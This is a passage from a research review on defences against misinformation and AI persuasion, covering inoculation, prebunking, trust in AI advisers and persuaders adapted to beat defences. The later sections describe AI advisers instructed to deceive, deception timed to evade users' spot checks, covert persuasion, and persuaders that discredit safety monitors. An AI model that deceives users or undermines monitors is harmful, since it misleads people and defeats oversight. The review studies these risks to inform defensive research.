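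Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore went back to the data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. They measured discernment with AUC and used a separate index for response bias. The control groups had played Tetris or done nothing. The table gives the average changes in standard deviations:

| | Played the game | Control groups | Difference |
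|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in discernment | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Shift towards suspicion | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

They conclude that the games made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true news from false.

The 2019 data showed a small gain in AUC, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of posts. The two true posts reported well-known news that players already rated as highly reliable, so only the invented false posts left much room for doubt. A later study in India found a larger gain, of 0.45 standard deviations. Its 1,002 participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, always in the same order, so the second set may have been easier.

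Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested that explanation on 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order. AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Even participants who saw the sets in the original order showed no gain, so easier headlines can't be the whole explanation for the earlier result. The study was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations but could have missed a much smaller one, especially because each test had only two true headlines.

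Several leading proponents of inoculation then published their own reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

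The papers may disagree partly because the 2023 estimate is imprecise. The 2023 paper's difference of 0.08 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38, calculated from its test statistic. That range is compatible with a modest benefit, which a much larger pool of experiments could detect. The papers do conflict on suspicion, however, because the interval for the 2023 estimate of 0.41 runs from about 0.09 to 0.73.

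The two analyses also covered different treatments, since the earlier one included only two games and the later one included videos. A video about one technique may be easier to learn from than a game about six. But Simchon and colleagues found a benefit for games as well, so this can't fully explain the conflict. Another possible reason is that several older data sets had no control group, and people may become warier of posts just from seeing them twice. The control groups in the table also shifted towards suspicion.

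In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false posts with unrealistically clear signs of being false, combining them wouldn't remove it. Stafford also cites independent work by Hoes and colleagues, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false. He still came away somewhat more convinced that inoculation works.

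An earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also found that inoculation improved discernment, but only 12 of its 42 studies measured how well people told credible from non-credible information. Seabrooke and colleagues note that inoculation mostly lowered ratings of real news in the studies included in both this meta-analysis and the 2023 reanalysis.

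The effect may vary from one lesson to the next. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested six videos on about 3,200 people, using test items with and without manipulative content. All six helped viewers detect the technique, but only the videos on polarisation and the straw man fallacy, which misrepresents an opponent's argument to make it easier to attack, significantly improved discernment. A video on moving the goalposts, or changing the standard of proof once someone has met it, seemed to make people distrust relevant content in general. The benefit was also narrow in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, where an inoculation about accuracy helped people with false statements in favour of delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations, but not with true statements or with false ones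 that supported action.

### Manipulative content and false content

Many inoculation studies have participants judge whether invented posts are manipulative or reliable. Because a true headline can be manipulative and a false one can be calm, getting better at this task may show little about whether people can tell true claims from false ones.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The studies used true and false headlines, each with or without emotional manipulation, to test separately whether people could spot manipulation and whether they could judge truth. Inoculating people against emotional manipulation helped them notice it but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. Adding an accuracy prompt to the inoculation did help them do this, because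 they believed true headlines more.

The first result is to be expected, because Pennycook and colleagues had made emotional manipulation equally common in true and false headlines. Recognising a technique helps people identify false claims only to the extent that the technique is more common in false claims than in true ones. Suppose 25% of claims are false, and that 60% of false claims but only 30% of true ones use emotional language. A claim that uses it then has a 40% chance of being false. If 60% of both kinds use it, the chance stays at 25%, so noticing the emotion doesn't help.

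Outside the laboratory, misinformation tends to contain more negative emotion than other content, as van der Linden and colleagues point out, so negative emotion is probably a somewhat useful cue there. The accuracy prompt may have helped by reminding people that their task was not to judge emotional language. Since the combination worked by raising belief in true headlines, it seems to have corrected too much doubt. If so, the prompt would also be a useful addition to inoculations that teach suspicion as a side effect.

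### A playbook of persuasion strategies

The most direct test on AI-written falsehoods is by Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They identified techniques to teach by having GPT-4o label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then grouped the results into 13 kinds of strategy. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims, and conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside fear and fabricated information.

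They turned this "playbook" into a briefing and added a reminder that a persuasion strategy "describes how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". The reminder is necessary because honest writers use most of the same strategies. A news report that quotes a health agency appeals to authority, and a true warning about a flood may frighten people. Someone who has just learned that misinformation uses authority and fear might reject both the report and the warning.

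Guo and colleagues compared five briefings by testing them first on a language model. They had GPT-4o-mini role-play 50 different Americans and rate how believable claims were, from 1 to 7. The claims were 240 false ones written by GPT-4o and 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources, all about events after the model's training data ended.

| Briefing | Gap between average ratings of true and false claims |
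|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 |

For this model, adding the reminder to the strategies mainly pushed the ratings further apart and did little to improve their order, since AUC was about 0.81 or 0.82 for both of the last two briefings. The reminder mattered more for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims about which that model reported no factual knowledge, learning the strategies alone *narrowed* the gap from 0.88 to 0.44, because the model came to doubt true claims. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96, and AUC ranked the briefings in the same order.

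In the human experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to the same five briefings. The two strategy groups read about the playbook and practised spotting strategies in three claims, with feedback. Everyone then rated 7 true and 13 false claims. The researchers had chosen the gap in advance as their main outcome. The full briefing widened it by 0.23 points compared with no briefing (p = .39) and by 0.32 points compared with the reminder alone, but neither difference was significant.

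The result on a secondary measure was more encouraging. The chance that a participant rated a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80% (p = .047, uncorrected for multiple tests). The briefing also widened the gap more for claims on topics that participants called unfamiliar (0.42 points, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) than for familiar ones (0.04 points, −0.43 to 0.50). The accuracy prompt showed no clear benefit for either kind. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who know the facts judge a claim directly, while those who don't have to rely on how it is presented.

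That explanation is plausible, but participants rated their familiarity after the briefing and after judging each claim, so either could have influenced their ratings. People also dropped out more often in the strategy groups (15%, against 8% elsewhere), so those who stayed may have been more motivated. Participants who had the full briefing seldom named a taught strategy, doing so in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% of explanations from participants who had no briefing.

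Average belief in true claims was practically the same in all five groups, between 5.08 and 5.09. This is the study's best evidence that the briefing didn't simply make people suspicious. It also means that the reminder had no excess suspicion to correct, because people who learned the strategies without it believed true claims just as much. Including the reminder is still a sensible precaution, since it takes a few seconds to read.

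Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims in the playbook's source corpus as true, so the corpus shows which strategies are common in misinformation but not whether they are more common there than in accurate news. Participants may also have told true claims from false ones partly by their style, because GPT-4o wrote all the false claims while the researchers compiled the true ones from published sources.

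### Practice with a chatbot and with AI failures

Szabó and colleagues tried to make inoculation more personal with MindFort, a website with a chatbot called Forty. Forty, which uses GPT-4o, starts by defending a misconception, such as the claim that brushing every day harms tooth enamel. When the user disagrees, it asks for evidence and suggests where to look, but leaves the user to build the refutation.

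The 61 participants in the analysis each completed four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. One lesson used the chatbot. In the other three, participants read a supportive essay, wrote their own refutation of four misconceptions, or had no preparation. After each lesson, they read a persuasive five-paragraph text that attacked a true belief and misused citations. They rated their certainty about the belief on a 15-point scale at the start of the lesson, before the attack and after it.

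| Preparation | Change in certainty during the attack | Change over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The chatbot looks best in the middle column, and its advantage over no preparation was significant. But in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between topics, that advantage was only 0.32 points and not significant (p = .39). Over the whole lesson, people lost the least certainty after simply reading, although no two conditions differed significantly on that measure. The columns don't add up exactly, probably because the researchers removed outliers before comparing averages. The results suggest that talking to the chatbot might work as well as the older methods, but they don't show that it works better.

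As in McGuire's experiments, every belief in the study was true and every attack was false, so the study couldn't measure discernment. The attack also came immediately after the preparation, so the study didn't test whether the benefit lasts.

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, draws on teaching courses about AI to propose that people practise on AI systems' own failures. Students begin by trusting an AI system too much, then catch it inventing a citation or flattering them into a bad idea. They then learn to decide for each task whether to accept the answer, verify it or ask a human expert. Komissarov regards merely telling students that AI makes things up as a supportive defence in McGuire's sense, and so weaker than letting it fool them in a safe setting.

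Komissarov says that nobody has tested this application of the theory, and offers only informal observations from the classroom. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept following the simulated AI even though most had noticed its mistakes, so seeing failures is evidently not enough by itself. People may need the other half of McGuire's treatment, in which they work out why the answer was wrong and how they could have known. A system's ordinary mistakes may also be poor preparation for deception, because they aren't designed to look convincing.

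### From headlines to long arguments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from headlines and short posts. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the typical claim was 17 to 19 words long, too short for an argument. A false proof or a misleading analysis of medical trials may run to several pages without using fear, outrage or a fake expert. Its only fault may be one wrong step, and being good at spotting emotional language does not help a reader find it.

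Surface cues may be especially unreliable for detecting deception by AI systems. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, sentiment and reading level did not indicate which explanations were deceptive. A persuader that knows which techniques people have learned to distrust can also avoid them.

Lessons about fallacies address the problem more directly, and the mixed results of the six videos suggest that some transfer better than others. The goalposts video may have led viewers to make the same error as AI fallacy detectors, which flag sound arguments that share a fallacy's pattern. A scientist who asks for stronger evidence after finding a flaw in an experiment seems to be moving the goalposts, but the request may be justified. Telling the difference usually takes some knowledge of the subject.

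Results are uncertain for the formats closest to real AI persuasion. MindFort's attacks were full essays with citations, but its benefit disappeared in the more careful analysis. In the AI Watchdog experiment, which involved whole conversations, the briefings had no significant effect on how often people followed manipulative suggestions.

Having people judge many examples, with feedback after each one, may be more promising than teaching them rules. Seabrooke and colleagues report that such practice markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Feedback exercises after *Bad News* also helped, though the effect was tiny. For AI reasoning, learners could judge pairs of honest and deceptive explanations and see the flaw after each answer, so they would practise accepting good arguments as well as rejecting bad ones. The training would help with new arguments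 only if false reasoning has patterns that people can learn, and a wrong step in a proof may have little in common with a trial left out of a medical summary.

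## How long protection lasts and what judges learn from experience

Lasting protection can mean three things. A lesson may keep protecting people for weeks after they take it. People who have worked with an AI helper may judge better on their own once it is gone. People who use the same AI adviser repeatedly may learn from its record how far to trust it. Researchers have mostly studied these in separate experiments, and the results are most encouraging for lessons.

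### How quickly a lesson fades

The best data on how protection fades come from inoculation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments in which 11,759 people were taught with a text, a game or a video. They took the test straight after the lesson, eight or nine days later, or about 29 days later, depending on the experiment and group. Some of those who waited 29 days also had a booster, a short repeat of the training, after eight or nine days.

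The text prepared readers for a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether people cause global warming. People who saw the petition without preparation lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%, while people who had just read the text raised theirs from 85% to 92%. The game was *Bad News*, after which players rated the reliability of misleading posts. The video explained emotional manipulation, and viewers then rated how manipulative various posts were, some of them neutral. The table shows how far trained people were ahead of untrained ones, in standard deviations with 95% intervals:

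| | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | 0.48 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Game | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | – | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days and much less in the three weeks after that. If it had kept losing the same share every day, an effect of only about 0.07 would have remained by day 29. The game lost more than two-thirds of its effect in nine days, but with only 674 participants, that experiment can't rule out a smaller lasting benefit. Some inoculation researchers had expected protection to grow for a few days as people absorbed the lesson, but Maertens and colleagues saw no sign of this.

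The evidence for boosters is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Repeating the text seemed to help, but the difference between one reading and two was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .085). A second version of the game had no significant effect at 29 days. Of the three boosters tested for the video, showing the same video again gave an effect of 0.25 and a reminder of the threat from misinformation gave 0.26, both close to the 0.23 for people with no booster. A new video that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation, without the warning, gave 0.44. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, its advantage over no booster is about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

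Maertens and colleagues conclude that protection lasts as long as people remember the lesson. In all three formats, people who remembered more of it resisted better, and the threat reminder didn't make people more motivated to defend themselves. But watching the original video twice improved memory-test scores slightly more than the memory booster did (0.33 versus 0.27 standard deviations) and added almost nothing to resistance, which fits their conclusion poorly. Perhaps the booster's new video made the lesson easier to apply, which a quiz about its content wouldn't measure. Attentive people may also remember more and judge better without one causing the other.

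These experiments measure resistance better than they measure discernment. The tests for the text and the game contained only misleading material. The video test included neutral posts, but its score was a difference between average ratings, the measure Higham and colleagues criticise.

The effects of persuasion also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that when British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later, similar to the 38% that remained for the text inoculation. But if people first hear an argument a month after the inoculation, their protection has weakened and the argument's effect has not yet faded.

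### Prebunking before an election

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested inoculations written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2024, 4,293 registered American voters read either a short article refuting one of five election rumours or an unrelated article about remote work. Everyone then read an article from the news site Breitbart that promoted the rumour.

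On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people without the inoculation and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among people with it. This effect of about half a point was smaller but still significant in a second survey one to three weeks later. The inoculation helped most when the misleading article was persuasive. An article about outdated voter rolls raised belief by one point among readers without the inoculation and by only 0.05 among readers with it. Another article, about vote totals that change after election day, convinced hardly anybody, and the inoculation against it made no difference.

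The researchers had refined their instructions to the model by reviewing its drafts on one rumour, then used the same instructions for the other four without editing its articles. They found no sign that the unedited articles worked less well. This would make it practical to answer new rumours quickly, provided that somebody supplies the facts, which in this case came from an American government agency.

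Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026) repeated the test with 5,432 voters just before the November 2024 presidential election and contacted them again just after it. This time most people discussed the rumours with a chatbot instead of reading an article.

| Effect of prebunking (0 to 10 scale) | Immediately | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the targeted rumours | −0.32 (−0.43 to −0.21) | −0.20 (−0.35 to −0.05) |
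| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 (−0.65 to −0.31) | −0.44 (−0.71 to −0.16) |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) | +0.08 (−0.06 to 0.21) |

The intervals come from the paper's standard errors. Articles and chatbots reduced belief in rumours by similar amounts, but the article group had only 624 people, so the study could easily have missed a small difference. A plain article costs less and may work as well.

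The most surprising result, in the middle row, is that people prepared for rumours about non-citizens voting also became less inclined to believe rumours about voter rolls, and vice versa. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to election misinformation. Every rumour in the test falsely alleged a problem, so the result could also reflect a general reluctance to believe that anything went wrong in an election. Adding a true report of a counting error to the test would help distinguish these explanations.

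Confidence in the election itself rose less. In the first experiment, the gain had disappeared by the second survey. In the second experiment, the election took place between the surveys, and Republicans' confidence in the count rose sharply after their candidate won. That change was several times larger than the effect of the prebunking, so the researchers can't tell whether the effect wore off or became too small to detect.

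Both election experiments presented the misleading articles minutes after the inoculation. The later survey therefore shows that people's belief in the misleading claims stayed lower, but not whether they could resist new misinformation a week later. Maertens and colleagues tested this with their text by delaying the petition.

### What people can do once the AI helper is gone

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month to test whether an AI system that helps people spot falsehoods also teaches them to do it alone. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and argued for the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

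Accuracy was on average 21 percentage points higher after the discussion than before it. On the new items, though, unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. In the terms used for AI conclusions, H went down and F stayed about the same, so participants became more trusting and worse at telling real items from fake.

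The obvious explanation is that people came to depend on the AI. They had reason to, because the researchers had removed every item the AI got wrong. The share of participants' messages that agreed with the AI rose from about 21% to 28%, while signs of independent thinking stayed near 7%. Eighteen of the 67 participants began as sceptics and became more confident in the AI. Some of these eighteen said it had taught them how to check the news, but participants as a group did not get better at it.

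But the study had no control group that did the same tasks for a month without AI. Such a group would have shown whether accuracy also falls because people get bored, tire by the end of a 40-minute session or face harder items later on. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks. A control group would have helped to interpret these losses too.

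Participants' judgements at the start of each session are a partial substitute, since they came before that day's AI help. Their accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not significant (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7). If the AI did lasting damage to people's skills, these judgements should have shown it. Accuracy at the end of the session fell by 8.5 points more, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points by a rough calculation, so it could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues mention short-term dependence and fatigue as possible causes. The fall was concentrated on fake items, but this doesn't show which cause is right, because a tired person who stops inspecting the pictures and answers "real" by default would produce the same pattern.

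The study does show fairly well that three sessions of good AI help produced no measurable improvement in unaided judgement. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves, which would explain the result, since the AI did most of the checking. It also cites older research in which people seldom noticed, unless prompted, that a rule they already knew applied to a new case. No one has yet tested the theory's central claim about AI-assisted practice.

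The same data offer weak evidence that questions might teach more than answers. When the AI asked guiding questions, participants tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, not significant) but better on new ones afterwards (0.29, p = .047). With 21 conversational strategies and several outcomes to compare, a result that close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance.

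### Learning which adviser to trust

A judge who can't assess an argument might still know whether its source is usually right. To test whether people learn this from experience, Jones and colleagues had each participant discuss five quiz questions with a single AI adviser. On the first four questions, some advisers always argued for the right answer and some always argued for the wrong one. Only some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation.

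The third of their four experiments is the cleanest, because the researchers randomly assigned both the adviser's record and the feedback. For the fifth question, they chose one that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Whatever its record, the adviser now argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
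|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People clearly learned from the advisers' records when they got feedback, but not when they didn't. Without feedback, the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row did at least as well as the one that had always been right (48% against 38%, not a significant difference). An earlier pair of experiments, on questions that people were unsure about, found the same pattern. The good adviser persuaded people 95% of the time and the bad one 61% with feedback, compared with 90% and 89% without it.

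All four percentages in the table measure overreliance, since the advice on the fifth question was always false. Feedback lowered acceptance of this false advice by 27 percentage points when the adviser had a bad record, but raised it by 29 points when the adviser had a good one. Averaged over both advisers, feedback made almost no difference to how many falsehoods people accepted. The test understates the value of feedback, because outside an experiment an adviser with a good record is usually right the next time too. Still, it shows that learning whom to trust doesn't help people reject the occasional false answer from a system with a good record.

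People without feedback could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They rejected many false answers but trusted the adviser no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

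Even people who knew the adviser was unreliable couldn't tell why. After feedback exposed four wrong answers, participants in the first experiment rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead. Someone who mistakes deception for error may ask the same system to check its work.

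The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and participants always received feedback. On the last question, participants followed the AI's advice 55% of the time if it had been right on half the earlier questions, and 90% of the time if it had been right on all of them. For human advisers, the same difference in record raised the figure only from 45% to 51%, which was not significant. Trust in the AI was also high from the start. Participants followed its advice 83% of the time on the first question where it disagreed with them, before it had any record. So experience mostly lowers trust in the AI, and only when someone reveals its errors.

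### Confidence, effort and expertise

Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage only when the judge was already confident. When judges were 50% confident in their answer, advisers were about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 points, mostly because confident judges who were right were much harder to persuade. But confidence alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, since 45% of the answers that judges gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

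In the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were about four percentage points less likely to accept the adviser's answer. This effect is small compared with the 27 points from feedback. It may also reflect a general resistance to advice more than an ability to tell good advice from bad, because the analysis combined right and wrong advice. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly beforehand, but they were no harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues conclude that willingness to think carefully may protect people better than knowing the subject. The expertise ratings are rough, however, and only 3% of participants called their expertise advanced.

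### Judging without an answer key

The feedback in these experiments was immediate, correct and free. People who ask AI systems for advice rarely get such feedback. It may take years to find out that advice about diet or investment was wrong, and even then the outcome depends on much besides the advice. Disputes about history or politics may never have an answer that everyone accepts. Users also tend to ask about things they don't know, where they are least able to notice an error.

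One way around this is to check a random sample of an adviser's answers and use the results to judge the rest. This takes many checks if the adviser is mostly right. An adviser that is wrong one time in ten has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of answering four questions correctly in a row. A user would have to check 29 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. The bad adviser in the experiments was wrong every time, so it was about as easy to identify as an unreliable adviser can be.

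Sampling also relies on the assumption that the system errs as often on questions people can check as on questions they can't. That may be reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but a deceptive system could avoid detection by answering honestly on questions people might check.

### Getting used to warnings

Live monitors and standing disclaimers are also subject to habituation, meaning that people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work on habituation as one reason for limiting DISARM to a single compulsory notice, but their experiment lasted one short session, so it can't show whether people would still read the tags after a month.

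People could ignore an alert for two reasons. They may stop noticing it because it always looks the same, in which case varying its appearance might help. Or they may learn that it is often wrong, in which case only a more accurate monitor would help. Comparing how AI Watchdog's users responded to their first and last few alerts would give an early estimate of how fast the alerts' effect declines.

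The threat booster in the video experiment by Maertens and colleagues may be the closest thing to a test of repeated warnings. It reminded people that misinformation was dangerous but taught them nothing new, and 20 days later they were hardly more resistant than people who got no reminder. A warning repeated before every conversation might work better because people would see it when they need it, but nobody seems to have measured that over more than one session.

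### Which defences have a follow-up

The longest follow-ups come from tests on human-written material or short invented posts. When defences were tested on AI arguments, the last measurement usually came minutes after the first.

| Defence | What people had to judge | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation by text, game or video (Maertens and colleagues) | A misleading petition, social media posts | About 29 days later |
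| AI-written prebunking (Linegar and colleagues) | Published articles promoting rumours | One to three weeks later |
| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | A chatbot's answers to good and vague prompts | Two days later |
| Warning before a political conversation (Orchinik and Rand) | An AI told to persuade them | Right after the conversation |
| DISARM (Smith and colleagues) | An AI told to manipulate them | Right after the conversation |
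| AI Watchdog (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | A chatbot with scripted manipulation | During the tasks |
| LLM wardens (Wachowiak and colleagues) | Honest and manipulative AI advisers | The decision in each scenario |

Only the workshop tested people on AI answers after a delay, and those answers were poor because the prompts were incomplete. No defence here has been tested after a delay against an AI that is trying to deceive. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people were harder for an AI to persuade after playing the part of a language model in training, but it also leaves how long the effect lasts to future work.

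More is known about how long the effects of manipulation last than about how long defences last. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), changes in behaviour after manipulative AI messages were still present a week later. A follow-up study of a defence would have to go beyond asking participants again what they believe and give them a new conversation with a new falsehood, along with some conversations with an honest adviser, to see whether they still reject false claims without rejecting sound advice.

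Longer experiments could also change our view of what people need protection from. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants after a single conversation in which the AI argued openly. At least on this topic, two months of covert persuasion had so little effect that a warning that halves the effect of an open argument would have very little to reduce.

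## Defences against persuaders optimized to defeat them

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a persuader's instructions or messages and then measured how well a defence worked. Outside an experiment, whoever runs a persuasive AI system can see which arguments fail and replace them. An adaptive persuader changes its arguments, or is trained, in response to the defence it faces. A defence that does well in a single experiment could therefore give little protection once persuaders have adapted to it.

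### Three tests and a worst-case measure

Tests of a defence differ in how much information the persuader has about it. In an unaware test, the persuader has none. In an informed test, it receives a description of the defence and how it works. In a trained test, developers train the persuader on judges who have the defence, reinforcing whatever succeeds.

Wachowiak and colleagues tested their wardens against a manipulative adviser whose instructions didn't mention a warden. No published trial with human judges appears to have used a persuader trained against the defence it faced. Each of the closest experiments lacks human judges, a defence or a persuader that adapts.

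A trained test should report worst-case protection, which is the smallest reduction in belief shift over all the strategies the persuader could use. If S is the largest shift the persuader can achieve without the defence, and D(s) is the shift it achieves with strategy s when the judge has the defence, then

worst-case protection = the smallest value of S − D(s)

In an invented example, a persuader has three strategies:

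| Strategy | Shift without the defence | Shift with the defence | Reduction from 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stories | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 (50%) |
| Many facts | 13 | 12.5 | 2.5 (17%) |
| Flattery | 3 | 3 | 12 (80%) |

An experiment with a fixed persuader that tells emotional stories would report 50% protection. But a persuader that switches to facts still achieves 12.5 points, compared with the 15 it could achieve without the defence, so the worst-case protection is 17%. The calculation measures every strategy against the same 15 points. If it instead compared each strategy's results with and without the defence, flattery would look like the main weakness because the defence doesn't reduce its effect, even though flattery persuades hardly anyone.

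Worst-case protection can even be negative. If people become less careful whenever a monitor gives no warning, a persuader that never triggers it might change their views more than it could have without the monitor.

Adaptation can also make a defence not worth having, because the persuader can reduce its benefit while its harm stays the same. The wardens, for example, did more good than harm if more than about 20% of advisers were manipulative. If adaptation cut the benefit to a third, as in the invented example, that threshold would rise to about 42%.

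### An attacker with the same playbook

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker has the same knowledge as the defender. They had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events. It wrote some with no information about persuasion strategies, and others with a list of strategies, figures on how common each one is in misinformation, or details of which ones tend to appear together. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 100 Americans, who rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7.

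Without a briefing, the simulated judges gave an average rating of 2.68 to claims written without strategy knowledge and 2.94 to claims from the most successful approach, which used patterns from the whole collection of misinformation. The full briefing lowered ratings by 0.60 on average. The rating for the most successful approach fell to about 2.36, well below the original 2.68 for claims written without strategy knowledge. A smaller check with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge gave a similar result.

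Guo and colleagues conclude that the briefing more than offset the attacker's gain, but they compare an informed attacker facing briefed judges with an uninformed attacker facing unbriefed ones. An attacker who expects briefed judges would want to know which claims work best on them. The briefing made claims from every approach less believable, but knowledge of strategy could still help the attacker. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, the three less informed approaches averaged about 2.22 after the briefing, and the most successful approach led them by about 0.14 points, compared with 0.16 before. Another approach, which used patterns specific to each topic, lost its advantage, falling from 2.93 to 2.19.

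This attacker was also an easy test of the defence. It imitated the common misinformation patterns that the briefing describes, and nothing suggests that it had access to the briefing. An attacker with access might have used fewer of those patterns. Even its best claims were less believable than real fact-checked claims about the same events, which had an average rating of 3.13. Because every claim was false, the lower ratings could reflect general suspicion as much as an ability to tell true from false.

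The choice of simulated judges matters most, because in the other experiments by Guo and colleagues, the same briefing improved GPT-4o-mini's discernment far more than people's. The researchers used simulated judges in the attacker experiment partly because they thought it inappropriate to show participants so much deliberately persuasive falsehood. Anyone planning to test a trained persuader on people would face the same problem.

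### Warning people about the inoculation

A persuader can also attack the defence without changing its arguments. Banas and Miller tested this on people in *Inducing Resistance to Conspiracy Theory Propaganda* (2013), using a film that claimed a conspiracy lay behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Inoculation messages that answered the film's factual claims or its reasoning made viewers more resistant to it. But the messages protected people less when they first read a warning about the inoculation itself, a tactic Banas and Miller call metainoculation.

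Metainoculation probably works like an ordinary forewarning, except that people prepare to resist the defender instead of the persuader. If they mainly defend the view they already hold, as Wood and Quinn's review suggested, metainoculation would help false views persist.

An AI system could do something similar by telling users that fact-checkers are biased or that safety alerts are usually wrong. Some of those remarks might be true, since the monitor in the AI Watchdog experiment raised a fair number of false alarms. But the tactic draws attention to a warning the user might have ignored, and a monitor could issue an alert when the persuader attacks it. The tactic's success may also depend on timing, because in the experiment the warning came before the inoculation. Nobody seems to have tested the tactic with an AI persuader, but a study of warnings or monitors could do so by adding one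 condition.

### What optimization does to persuasion and accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how to make AI more persuasive. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They didn't give participants any defence, so the study measures how much optimization helps a persuader, but not how well any defence works against an optimized one.

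The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes one method that used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open-source models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

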